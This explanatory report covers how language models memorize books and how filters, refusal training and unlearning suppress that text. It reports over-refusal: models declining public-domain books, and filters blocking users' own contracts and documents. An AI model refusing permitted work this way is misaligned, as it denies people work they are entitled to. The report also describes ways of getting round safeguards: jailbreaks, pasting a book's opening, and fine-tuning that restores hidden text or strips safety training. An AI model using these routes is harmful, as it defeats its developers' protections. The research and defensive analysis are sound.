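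By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49% of *The Alchemist*, 12.5% of *Beloved* and under 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*. For most of the 200 books, the figure was below 2%. Two other models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorized only about 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*. Meta trained several generations of Llama on Books3, and the newer models typically memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar size. So the developer can't use results for another company's model, or even for its own previous one, to estimate how much of the publisher's novel its model has memorized.

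These percentages do not mean that a user could extract that share of the book. The test repeatedly gives the model correct text from the book, so a user would need at least half of the book to recover the other half this way. Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-perfect copy of *Harry Potter* from a few opening words, which is much stronger evidence that a user could extract a book, though Cooper, Lemley and colleagues call it an extreme case.

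The figures also depend on how much preceding text the model is given. When this increased from 50 tokens to 800, the share of *Beloved* that appeared memorized rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%. The increase revealed nothing new for the 2025 novel in the same comparison, so the extra context did not make just any book look memorized. A low score with little preceding text is therefore weak evidence that a book is absent.

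### Books in commercial chatbots

Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot usually cannot see token probabilities, and the company's safeguards may hide text the model would otherwise produce. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four such systems on thirteen books, eleven still under US copyright. They supplied a short passage from each book's opening and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

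The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Approximate cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
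| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced over 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, the last two in the public domain. Most runs on the in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. All four systems failed at the first step on a romance novel, *The Duchess War*, and on a control novel published in July 2025.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking. They used different settings for each model, chose the ones that recovered the most text, and generally reported a single run. GPT-4.1's 4.0% reflects its refusals more than what it memorized. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more of the text when they started again from the beginning of each chapter. Even 4.0% of this book is about 3,200 words, enough to matter to a publisher. All four models date from 2025,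 so the figures are a poor guide to the chatbots on sale now.

A chatbot also rarely receives the opening of a passage on its own. The opening may follow instructions or retrieved documents. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, put related or irrelevant documents in front of 50,000 passages of web text and tested three small open-weight models. Most passages that were extractable on their own stayed extractable. The added documents made some other passages extractable, but suppressed a larger number.

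Nearly all of these changes involved passages close to the study's cutoff, a probability of about one in nine million, so an ordinary user would almost never see them either way. The strongly memorized passages remained stable, which matters more in practice because it means a developer cannot count on retrieved documents to stop a chatbot from reciting a novel it has memorized well.

### How typical these books are

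TechnoLlama says Cooper, Lemley and colleagues' results confirm that memorization of books is extremely rare, with *Harry Potter* and *1984* as outliers in one model. It argues that models memorize only text repeated excessively in their training data, such as famous poems and boilerplate, and that developers can reduce the problem by removing duplicates. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) accepts that all models memorize but argues that people overstate the threat. It reasons that an isolated passage does not compete with the book it came from, so memorization alone should not defeat a fair use defense. The group would like models to retain more, because that would make them more useful.

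The averages support TechnoLlama, since Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen sequences from Books3. But a model with that average could still have memorized all of *1984*, and a lawsuit by George Orwell's estate would be about that book. Calling the heavily memorized books "outliers" is also too strong, because the same model had memorized more than 10% of many of the 200 books, and *The Alchemist* was in the random half of the sample.

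Duplication probably explains much of this memorization. The seven largest models, from several companies, had all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, and both contain lines widely quoted online. It is less clear whether duplication explains why Llama memorized more of *The Alchemist* than its rivals did. Meta's training data may have contained more copies of the book, or Meta may have trained on them more often, but outsiders cannot check.

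Neither study shows what share of all books a model has memorized, because Cooper, Lemley and colleagues picked half of their sample by hand, and Ahmed and colleagues mostly tested books that Llama was already known to have memorized. Cooper also co-wrote most of the studies above, including the one by Hayes and colleagues, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

Skeptics also object that a model generating text at random will eventually produce any passage. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that the number of tries is what matters, and that no realistic number would produce a comparable passage from a new novel. The skeptics have a stronger case about how common memorization is and what courts should do about it.

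The variation between books is also a problem for plaintiffs. In a class action, they have to show that the members suffered a common injury, and Cooper, Lemley and colleagues think this may be impossible for claims about memorization. Models can memorize different amounts even of books by the same author. Each publisher, including the one in the opening example, would therefore need results for its own books.

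### What the tests miss

Extraction tests check for particular wording, but a model can draw heavily on a book without repeating its wording. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, they recovered 0% of the book. But the model had written its own version of the opening, with the same doomed young knight facing the same pale creatures in the same forest. A court might find this too close to the original, and the writers suing in New York over plot summaries would argue that it is. The researchers often saw borrowed characters, plot elements and themes in text that did not match the original wording, from all four chatbots, but they did not measure how much was borrowed.

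Matching tests are even less able to detect imitation of style. A model could write a convincing new chapter in a living novelist's style that shares no 50-token passage with the novelist's books. Such imitation may not infringe copyright, but it is often what upsets authors most.

An extraction test can also miss personal data, such as a diagnosis that a model learned from a hospital letter but reproduces in different words. An evaluator has to ask about the patient in several ways and compare the answers with its answers about people who were not in the training data, since the model may be guessing a common illness.

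The developer's safety team would learn very little from an extraction test. A model might be unable to recite a paragraph of any virology paper and still explain the methods to a novice, correct the novice's mistakes and suggest substitutes for missing equipment. To measure that ability, the team needs questions and practical tasks that require the knowledge, and experts to judge the answers.

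## Blocking outputs with filters and refusal training

Once the developer knows that its model can reproduce the publisher's novel, the quickest remedy is to stop the text from reaching users, although this leaves the novel in the model's weights. The developer can check each response for the text before sending it, add an instruction to every conversation not to reproduce it, or train the model to decline requests for it.

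### Matching responses against protected text

The simplest filter checks for copied wording. An engineer splits the protected texts into short overlapping pieces and indexes them. The software splits each response the same way and looks up the pieces. If enough consecutive pieces match, it withholds the response, cuts it short or adds a reference to the source.

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers, has had a filter of this kind since June 2022. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes it as an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Copilot now compares each suggestion and the surrounding code with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. Customers can instead choose to see the matching suggestion with a link to the original code, so that they can comply with its license. GitHub says that typically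 fewer than 1% of suggestions match public code.

A match of 150 characters is only two or three lines of code, so the filter is fairly strict about copying from the code in its index. But the index leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. A copy with renamed variables would presumably get through as well.

Google runs a similar check on Gemini. When a response fails, it ends with the stop code RECITATION, which Google Cloud's *vertexai.preview.generative models.FinishReason* describes as a flag for "unauthorized citations". Google's *Troubleshooting guide* advises developers to make their prompts more distinctive and to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose less probable words more often. This may help someone who wants original text, but it won't help someone who needs the exact wording of a contract.

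A filter can also act while the model is still writing. MemFree, a method from 2023, checks each possible next word and rules out any that would complete a copied sequence, so the model has to continue with a different one. In *SHIELD* (2024), Liu, Sun and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3 for the first 100 words of *Harry Potter* with MemFree switched on. The output began like the book, then drifted into an invented version in which the Dursleys are proud that their neighborhood has no strange people in it. This might satisfy the publisher, but the reader gets a fake quotation that isn't marked as fake.

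Liu, Sun and colleagues' own system, also called SHIELD, looks for protected text in the prompt or the draft response and checks the work's copyright status online. It then instructs the model to refuse requests for word-for-word copies but allow summaries and questions about the book. In tests on a small version of Llama 3, MemFree shortened the longest passage copied from a copyrighted book by about 85% and SHIELD by about 97%. The refusal rate rose from 5% to 95% with SHIELD and hardly changed with MemFree. CoTaEval, another 2024 comparison, covered system prompts, filters and unlearning, and found that no method did best on every measure.

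### Characters, names and instructions

To block pictures of a character such as Spiderman, an image generator needs a classifier, a second model trained to recognize the character. Text matching doesn't work because a new picture of Spiderman need not share any pixels with earlier ones. Bogen and colleagues point out that the classifier probably has to learn what Spiderman looks like from pictures of him. A company that removed every such picture from its generator's training data would therefore still need some for the filter. A method that catches copies of one drawing of Mickey Mouse may also miss copies of another.

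Blocking prompts takes fewer resources than checking the generated images. Stability AI blocked the prompts that Getty had complained about during Getty's lawsuit against it in London. But users can get around a list of forbidden words by describing what they want, for example by asking for a superhero in red and blue who climbs walls instead of naming Spider-Man.

Names are tempting to block because they are easy to match. In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Several other names had the same effect, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had once falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery. The block stopped ChatGPT from repeating this falsehood, but also from making true statements about Hood or anyone who shares his name. France's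 CNIL later advised against blacklists, which have this weakness.

The developer can also put an instruction in the system prompt, which is text it adds to every conversation before the user's first message. An example is an instruction never to quote more than a sentence from a novel. An engineer can write or change the instruction in minutes. Bogen and colleagues call such instructions generally imprecise, because the model processes them only as more text to continue from, and its response isn't guaranteed to follow them.

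### Refusal training

To train a model to refuse, engineers collect requests it should decline, pair them with suitable refusals, and fine-tune it on the pairs. They may also have people rate its responses and train it toward the higher-rated ones. If the examples are all refusals, the model may start to refuse every request for a quotation, so engineers also need requests for text from public-domain books, paired with full answers. The model then has to produce the right response from little more than a title, although copyright status varies between countries and more works enter the public domain every January.

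Refusals can also depend on how the user phrases the request. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused 98% of direct requests for the first 100 words of a copyrighted best seller. When they pasted in the first 50 words without asking for anything, it never refused. Its continuations did not always match the book, but the longest match was far longer than in the direct requests. They also tried 76 known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Most had little effect, and GPT-4o still refused 91% of the time, but a few produced very long copies.

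An output filter does not have this weakness, because it checks the response regardless of how the user asked for it. But refusal training can cover requests that no text filter would catch, such as a request to retell a novel scene by scene. The safety team cannot rely on text matching either, so it has to use refusal training or a classifier that judges what a response is about.

### Harmless responses that get blocked

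Suppose a chatbot sends a million responses a day and 100 of them infringe copyright. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would block 95 infringing responses and about 1,000 non-infringing ones, so more than nine in ten blocked responses would be non-infringing. It would also let through five infringing responses a day, or about 1,800 a year.

Most of the blocked responses are harmless because infringing responses are so rare. For most blocks to be correct, the filter would have to flag fewer than about one in 10,500 harmless responses. The developer could get closer to this rate by requiring a longer match, but the filter would then miss more short copies.

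The same arithmetic applies to a filter for hazardous knowledge, but the safety team may reasonably choose to block more legitimate answers in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. A publisher can usually be compensated if a copyright filter misses five recitations a day, while a single hazardous answer that reaches the wrong person could do enormous harm. A biology student who gets no answer has to look in a textbook.

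A thousand wrong blocks in a million would hardly bother most users, but the blocks fall mostly on people who have good reason to work with existing text. In *finishReason*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, Daniel describes a legal assistant built on a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. Its users upload their own contracts, leases and police reports for analysis, and Gemini increasingly cut off its responses partway through because they might resemble copyrighted works. Halas, in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, could not get Gemini to translate a website because the filter kept citing the site itself as the source. Halas owned the site, but a reply on the forum said there was no way to bypass the check.

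The filter seems to check only whether the wording matches something, not where the model got it. A copyright filter could reasonably ignore text the user has just pasted in, since repeating it isn't evidence of what the model memorized. But this would also make it easy for users to have the chatbot reproduce and rework a pirated chapter, so Google may have decided against it.

These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often Gemini blocks harmless responses. Liu, Sun and colleagues measured refusals, though in models that are now old. They requested 50 copyrighted best sellers and 100 popular public-domain books, both by title and by pasting in the opening. The table gives the share of requests that each of four models refused.

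| Model | Copyrighted books refused | Public-domain books refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 17% |

Claude 3 Haiku refused requests for copyrighted and public-domain books equally often, so its refusals apparently did not depend on copyright status. It refused one user's request for the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, published in 1859, on the grounds that this would copy protected material. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, because it refused only requests for public-domain books.

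In *LLMs and Memorization* (2024), Mueller, Görge and colleagues found that a developer can reduce copying of copyrighted text with or without also suppressing public-domain text. They requested text from 20 copyrighted and 20 public-domain books and counted copied passages of more than 160 characters, a threshold taken from German rules on what users may post online. Between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the amount of copyrighted text the model reproduced fell by 98%, but the amount of public-domain text also fell, by 89%. The November version refused 91% of requests for public-domain books. Over the same months, the amount of copyrighted text GPT-4 reproduced fell by 77%, while the amount of public-domain text rose by 42%.

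GPT-4 still wrongly refused about 19% of the public-domain requests, sometimes after correctly stating when the book came out. In about 3% of a small sample of responses about copyrighted books, it said it would not provide the text and then provided it anyway.

More recent evidence is patchier. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT models occasionally cited copyright when they refused to repeat Wikipedia articles, which anyone may copy under an open license. ChatGPT's refusals to imitate Dickens in July 2026 suggest that the problem persists. But current models rarely refuse merely because a book is controversial. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) tested six models with 17 prompts about each of 400 books, half of which have faced restrictions, and only 0.07% of the 40,800 responses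 were refusals. The prompts did not test word-for-word quotation, where most copyright refusals arise.

### What fine-tuning brings back

A model that refuses to recite a novel may or may not still have the text memorized. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) tested this on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, all of which decline to recite long passages of protected books when asked directly. The researchers fine-tuned each model to turn plot summaries into prose in the style of a named author, a feature that a commercial writing tool might well offer. They then gave the models summaries of scenes from 81 books by 47 contemporary authors. The fine-tuning data did not include the book under test, and the summaries shared only short phrases with it, so any long exact passage had to come from pretraining.

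For 30 of the books, the researchers fine-tuned on the same author's other work. For the remaining 51, they fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested books by 32 other authors.

The researchers measured book memorization coverage, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five words. They generated 100 responses to each summary and counted every word of the book that fell within a matching run in any response, excluding phrases already in the summary.

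Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage averaged 7.4%, and no response matched more than 26 words in a row. The researchers ran the full baseline only on GPT-4o because of the cost, but the other two models behaved similarly in a preliminary test. Across the three models, coverage averaged 35% for books tested after fine-tuning on the same author's work and 49% for those tested after fine-tuning on Murakami's. The second group contains more best sellers, such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, which probably explains its higher average. The table shows GPT-4o's results for five of these books.

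| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run before | Longest run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 11 words | 394 words |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 18 words | 425 words |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 10.8% | 69.2% | 17 words | 444 words |
| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8% | 53.8% | 13 words | 354 words |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 13 words | 15 words |

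Cooper criticized this study for counting five-word matches, and the criticism is fair. When the researchers compared books with responses about unrelated books, coverage still averaged 11%. GPT-4o's 7.4% before fine-tuning is therefore no evidence of memorization, and much of the 25% for *Human Acts* may be ordinary phrases. In the Murakami experiment, 77% of the covered words were in runs of fewer than ten words. Only about 6% were in runs of 50 or more, equivalent to less than 3% of an average book.

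Chance cannot explain a run of 394 consecutive words from *Coraline*, and runs of at least 50 words covered 69% of that book. The headline figure of 85–90% is roughly right for a few famous titles, but it is far too high for *Human Acts*, whose publisher has little basis for complaint.

Five other randomly chosen pairings of authors gave similar results, so the effect is not specific to Murakami's novels. The researchers also got similar results when they fine-tuned the models on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels and tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. When they fine-tuned on machine-written stories instead, coverage rose only slightly and long copied passages almost disappeared, so learning to expand a summary is not enough to bring the text back. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues think real novels work because the pretraining data already included them, and further training on them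 reactivates what the models learned then.

The control is useful, but it covers only one test book. Besides being absent from the pretraining data, the synthetic stories are simpler than Woolf's novels and only 300 to 500 words long. A stronger control would use good literary prose too recent to be in that data. If the models then reproduced as much text as they did with Woolf's novels, the researchers' explanation would be wrong, though the copied passages would still have come from the weights.

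The most direct evidence that refusals hide text comes from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta published its weights from before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot, so the researchers could measure the same books at each stage. Coverage reached 92% in the base model, with one run of 2,680 words. In the chatbot version, it fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%, close to what chance alone would produce. After fine-tuning on Murakami, it rose to between 50% and 80%.

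Murakami's novels do not contain the text of these books, so the chatbot version must have held it before the fine-tuning. The pattern also held for two French novels, although all the fine-tuning was in English. Meta's training had therefore hidden most of the text without erasing it. Coverage did not fully return to the base model's level, so that training may have erased a little of the text, or the fine-tuning may have failed to recover all of it.

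Fine-tuning did not disable Gemini's output filter, which is separate from the model's weights. Gemini often returned an empty response with the RECITATION code, the title of the book and the position of the matching text. The filter seems to have reduced copying from some books. GPT-4o produced 716 separate runs of more than 20 words from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, while Gemini produced 69. But the filter also detected text from *Sapiens*, and Gemini still produced 85% of that book by the five-word measure, including 445 words in a single response. A filter that blocks most attempts may still let text through when someone makes a hundred attempts for every scene.

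Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books in the system that runs Gemini. They may be right, but an index of short excerpts or fingerprints could also identify the title. Either way, a publisher's lawyers would surely ask what the filter compares responses with.

Customers may also trigger such copying by accident. Prompting a model with a summary of one scene sometimes produced the text of another, and 23 different prompts led to the same passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*. A company that fine-tunes a model to write like a favorite author could publish that author's sentences without realizing it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through services that OpenAI and Google sell. A developer that sells fine-tuning should therefore at least apply its output filter to the customized models too.

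### When not emitting the text is enough

*A note on copyright protection in the LLM era*, by one of SHIELD's creators, makes the case for suppression. People who know a song by heart do not infringe copyright until they perform or copy it, and the note argues that the same should go for models. On this view, only reproducing the text creates legal exposure, so the developer just needs to stop the model from emitting it. That is much easier than making the model forget the text, and it does less damage to the model's other abilities.

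This argument is good where the law targets outputs. A reader who can't get the novel from the chatbot still has to buy it, even if the model has memorized it. The Munich court would reject the legal half of the argument because it treats lyrics memorized in a model as copies. But even there, a filter would prevent most of the practical harm to the publisher.

Filters are also quick to change. An engineer could add the publisher's novel to an index on the day the complaint arrives and remove it if the complaint proves unfounded, while retraining a large model takes months. Companies do not always move this fast, as GitHub's refreshes show. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, Martin_Phee describes what may have been a much quicker change at Google. Gemini had processed 24,000 documents from the US Food and Drug Administration's website without trouble, including 3,000 the day before,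 and then overnight began blocking many of its responses to the same prompt. If Google did update its filter, it could evidently do so without warning the people who relied on it.

The third advantage is control. A company that runs the model on its own servers can check every response, record what it blocks, and cut off an account that makes thousands of suspicious requests. Users cannot switch the filter off. Few measures would address the publisher's complaint about a hosted chatbot better than a matching filter. The developer can add refusal training so that the model declines requests instead of generating answers the filter would discard.

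All of this depends on the model staying on the company's servers. People who download the weights can leave out the filter and the system prompt, and nobody can recall their copies. Refusal training remains in the weights, but the Llama results show that it gives little protection. The researchers recovered most of the hidden text using one author's novels, and someone who wanted a particular book would have even more reason to keep going.

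SHIELD acknowledges that its system cannot protect downloadable models. For these, some of the same researchers proposed SUV in 2025, a method that changes a model's weights so that it no longer reproduces protected text from a book word for word but keeps its knowledge of the book. According to the note consulted for this report, the model loses almost none of its general ability. The note mentions no test of whether the text comes back after further fine-tuning, which is the most important test for a model anyone can fine-tune.

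The safety team faces the same problem, with more serious consequences. In earlier work cited by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on as few as ten harmful examples, and found that even harmless data could weaken that training. On a hosted service, the developer can refuse to fine-tune on suspicious data and keep checking the responses afterwards. If it publishes the weights, it can do neither, so someone who wants help with a pathogen can remove the refusals and use whatever relevant knowledge remains in the model. To prevent that, the developer has to change what the weights contain.

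## Unlearning: changing the weights after training

In unlearning, an engineer trains the finished model a little further so that it is less likely to produce the publisher's novel (the forget set) but behaves as before on everything else (the retain set). Running a single attempt takes little compute, but telling whether it worked is much harder. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) tried about 2,400 settings of seven methods on models of up to seven billion weights. The whole search took roughly 2,000 hours on high-end chips, or less than an hour per attempt.

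### Matching a model that never saw the data

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The formal definition of unlearning therefore compares probability distributions over models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write D for the training data, F for the forget set and D \ F for D without F. Unlearning is exact if these two procedures have the same distribution of results:

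Unlearn(Train(D), F) and Train(D \ F)

It is approximate if the distance between the distributions is no more than a chosen tolerance. One common version requires, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely under one procedure as under the other.

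This definition allows an unlearned model to retain facts about the removed text that also appear elsewhere in its training data. A model retrained without the novel could still give the hero's name, because reviews mention it, so an unlearned model that can't give the name doesn't match the retrained one. For large language models, nobody can calculate the distance between the two models' distributions. Researchers instead compare answers to a sample of questions, and many have no retrained model to compare against.

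### Retraining only a part

Exact methods still require retraining, but only of part of the system. In the best-known scheme, SISA, engineers split the training data into shards, train a model on each, and combine the models' answers. When someone asks for a document to be deleted, the engineers remove it from its shard and retrain only the model trained on that shard. With twenty equal shards, this takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining every model.

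*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls SISA prohibitively expensive for large language models. Each of the twenty models would also learn from only a twentieth of the text, which would probably make it much worse. Quotations from a popular novel and pirated copies of it would probably turn up in every shard, so the engineers would have to retrain all twenty models to remove it.

SISA cannot help with a model that was already trained without it. Every document in the training data adjusted the same weights, and each adjustment influenced later ones, so no part of the model corresponds to a single shard and could be retrained separately.

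### Gradient ascent and its collapse

Approximate methods adjust the finished model's weights to reduce a single number, the loss. Most use some version of

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

according to a survey by the same group, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. L_forget falls as the model loses the forget set. L_retain rises as the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets how much weight the engineer gives to that damage.

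The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. If π is the probability that the model gives to the forget text, ordinary training minimizes −log π, and gradient ascent uses

L_forget = log π

This loss has no minimum. Cutting π from one in ten to one in a hundred reduces the loss by exactly as much as cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million, so the method keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the text. The push even gets stronger as the probability falls. For a single token with probability p, the push on the model's score for that token is proportional to 1 − p, which rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as p falls from 0.99 to 0.01.

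The model's other abilities depend on the same weights and eventually collapse. *SUV* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model treated this way, when given the first words of *Harry Potter*, no longer recited the book but answered with rows of commas.

### Negative preference optimization

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a replacement for the gradient ascent loss, usually called NPO. It compares π with π₀, the probability before unlearning. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives the loss as

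L_forget = (2/β) · log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

where β is a setting the engineer chooses. As *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) explains, this loss has a lower bound, which makes training more stable. Differentiating it gives the same push as gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

w = 2(π/π₀)^β / (1 + (π/π₀)^β)

At the start, π equals π₀, so w is 1. With β = 1, once the text's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its starting value, w is 0.02/1.01, or about 0.02, and the updates have almost stopped. With β = 0.1, w is still 0.77 at the same point. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

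This brake can take effect too early to protect the publisher. Suppose the model starts with a 60% chance of reproducing a 50-token passage. Once training has cut that to 0.6%, NPO with β = 1 has nearly stopped lowering it, but someone who tried about 380 times would still have a 90% chance of getting the passage. A smaller β keeps lowering the probability for longer but brings back some of the risk of collapse. NPO doesn't always prevent collapse. In the *Harry Potter* test by Xu and colleagues, a model trained with NPO produced a jumble of unrelated words that included an advertisement for Cialis.

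### Scrambling the model's internal state

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, ignores π and works on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. The engineer picks a layer and a random direction u, then trains the model so that its activations h on forget data move toward one point in that direction:

L_forget = average of ‖h − c·u‖²

Here c sets how far away the point is. A matching term, the average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain set, keeps the activations on that set close to their original values h₀. If the method works perfectly, the later layers receive the same meaningless input for every forget text and can't give a specific answer to any of them.

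The unlearning method RMU can damage knowledge closely related to what it removes. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a small model on the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them. RMU reduced accuracy on those occupations to about chance, but it also reduced accuracy on the same people's majors from 99% to 19%.

Their own method, PINT, kept it at 97%. PINT does not push the activations toward one point. It reduces the statistical dependence between the model's final activations and the next token of the forget text, using a measure called HSIC that is zero when the two are independent. Shkabrii and colleagues also prove that

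EM − EM_guess ≤ C · √HSIC

where EM is the share of forget-set tokens that the model predicts correctly and EM_guess is the share it would get by guessing common words. C depends on the model and could grow during unlearning, though in their experiments it never grew enough to cancel the fall in HSIC. The bound covers the tokens of the forget set itself, so it says little about a model's ability to express the same knowledge in other words. The researchers also designed the test on majors to expose RMU's weakness, so it probably flatters PINT.

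### Wording, facts and hazardous knowledge

Unlearning for copyright reasons should target the wording of a text, but researchers have often tried to remove more. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained a model to replace its knowledge of the *Harry Potter* books with generic alternatives. *Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that later analyses found traces of the books in the model. A publisher has no right to make a model forget who Harry Potter is, so the experiment attempted something harder than the law requires.

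SUV is closer to what a publisher can demand. It searches each book for passages that the model reproduces, has the model write a continuation in a different genre, and trains it to prefer the new version. Two further techniques reduce changes to the weights that matter for other tasks. Given the first words about the Dursleys, the treated model called them "perfectly normal, boring people" and mentioned the money they had made from the wizarding world. The sentence is readable, and it shows that the model still retains information about the book.

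Three benchmarks dominate the field, and they test for different things.

| Benchmark | Material to forget | What the test measures | Result that counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | News articles or *Harry Potter* books | Copied wording, knowledge of the contents, and signs that the text was in the training data | Little overlap with the original, and no more signs of the text than in the retrained reference |
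| TOFU | Facts about fictitious authors | The probability of the correct answer compared with incorrect ones | The same pattern as in the retrained reference |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Multiple-choice questions with four options | 25%, the score from guessing |

TOFU suits privacy requests because it concerns individual facts about people. It fine-tunes models on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Repeating the fine-tuning without the forgotten authors produces the retrained reference and takes little compute. WMDP has no retrained reference, since nobody has defined the set of documents that gives a model its knowledge of, say, virology.

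A method can do well on one of these benchmarks and fail another. If an engineer applied SUV to virology papers, the model might stop reciting them but still answer WMDP's questions, because SUV is designed to keep knowledge of their contents. RMU was designed for hazardous knowledge, where losing some related biology may be acceptable. But a patient who wants one diagnosis deleted would not expect the model to lose everything else about them.

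Refusals can also score well without matching the reference. In TOFU, one fictitious author's father is a florist and his mother is a game developer. When asked about them, the retrained reference confidently describes them as a doctor and a military officer. A response of "I don't know" reveals nothing, but it doesn't match the reference's behavior. But for a real person, the refusal would be preferable, because an invented occupation could breach the GDPR's duty of accuracy.

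Safety teams may want unlearning to remove more knowledge than retraining without the data would. A model trained without any virology papers could probably still answer some of WMDP's questions from textbooks, so it may score above 25%.

### How well current methods work

For hazardous knowledge, the best recent scores are close to the target. Shkabrii and colleagues applied PINT to Llama 3 70B and reduced its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell only from 75.2% to 75.0%. That is an impressive result, but a safety team most needs to know whether someone could bring the knowledge back, and a multiple-choice score doesn't measure that.

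On smaller models, PINT was compared with six other methods in eight settings. Each method's score measured how much general ability the model kept at different levels of forgetting, with 1 as a perfect score. PINT averaged 0.95, and the best of the other methods averaged 0.90. In one setting, the data to be forgotten contained deliberately added random noise, which a statistical test can detect in the model even if no prompt would reveal it. PINT made the noise undetectable and preserved 91% of the model's usefulness, while the best of the other methods preserved 63%.

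Facts are harder to remove than wording. When Shkabrii and colleagues tested a model on MUSE's news articles, every method reduced the model's usefulness by at least a third before the model answered questions about the articles as poorly as the retrained reference. On word-for-word copying alone, PINT matched the reference and kept 91% of the model's usefulness, compared with 83% for gradient ascent and 68% for RMU. On this evidence, it is easier to stop a model from copying text, as publishers want, than to remove what it knows, as safety teams want.

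Xu and colleagues tested SUV on 500 well-known books with Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each of the model's continuations from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the original in the same order. After unlearning, the number of passages scoring above 0.7 fell from 751 to six, and the number above 0.2 fell from 5,133 to 1,176. MMLU accuracy fell from 65.4% to 64.6%.

These averages would reassure a developer more than a publisher, because one passage still scored 0.86 after unlearning. If that passage came from the publisher's novel, the publisher would still have a complaint. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model that had memorized little of the 500 books before unlearning. The 70B version, which had memorized nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book, would be a much harder test.

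### When requests keep coming

Most studies process a single forget set, but a developer has to unlearn repeatedly on the same model as new requests arrive from publishers, patients and others. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi et al., 2025) describes "cascading degradation", in which a series of requests reduces the model's general ability more than the same requests would if the developer handled each one on a fresh copy. Earlier unlearning has already weakened the model's memory of the later texts, so applying the same strength of unlearning to them is excessive.

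In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) measured this on a one-billion-weight Llama model. They split ten of TOFU's authors into five unlearning requests and measured usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1, on which the original model scored 0.599. Their fix, COP, records the directions that earlier forget sets used in each layer's inputs and removes them from every later update.

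| Method | After one request | After five requests | After five requests with COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.524 | 0.159 | 0.461 |
| NPO | 0.584 | 0.496 | 0.532 |
| Training the model to say "I don't know" | 0.562 | 0.037 | 0.465 |

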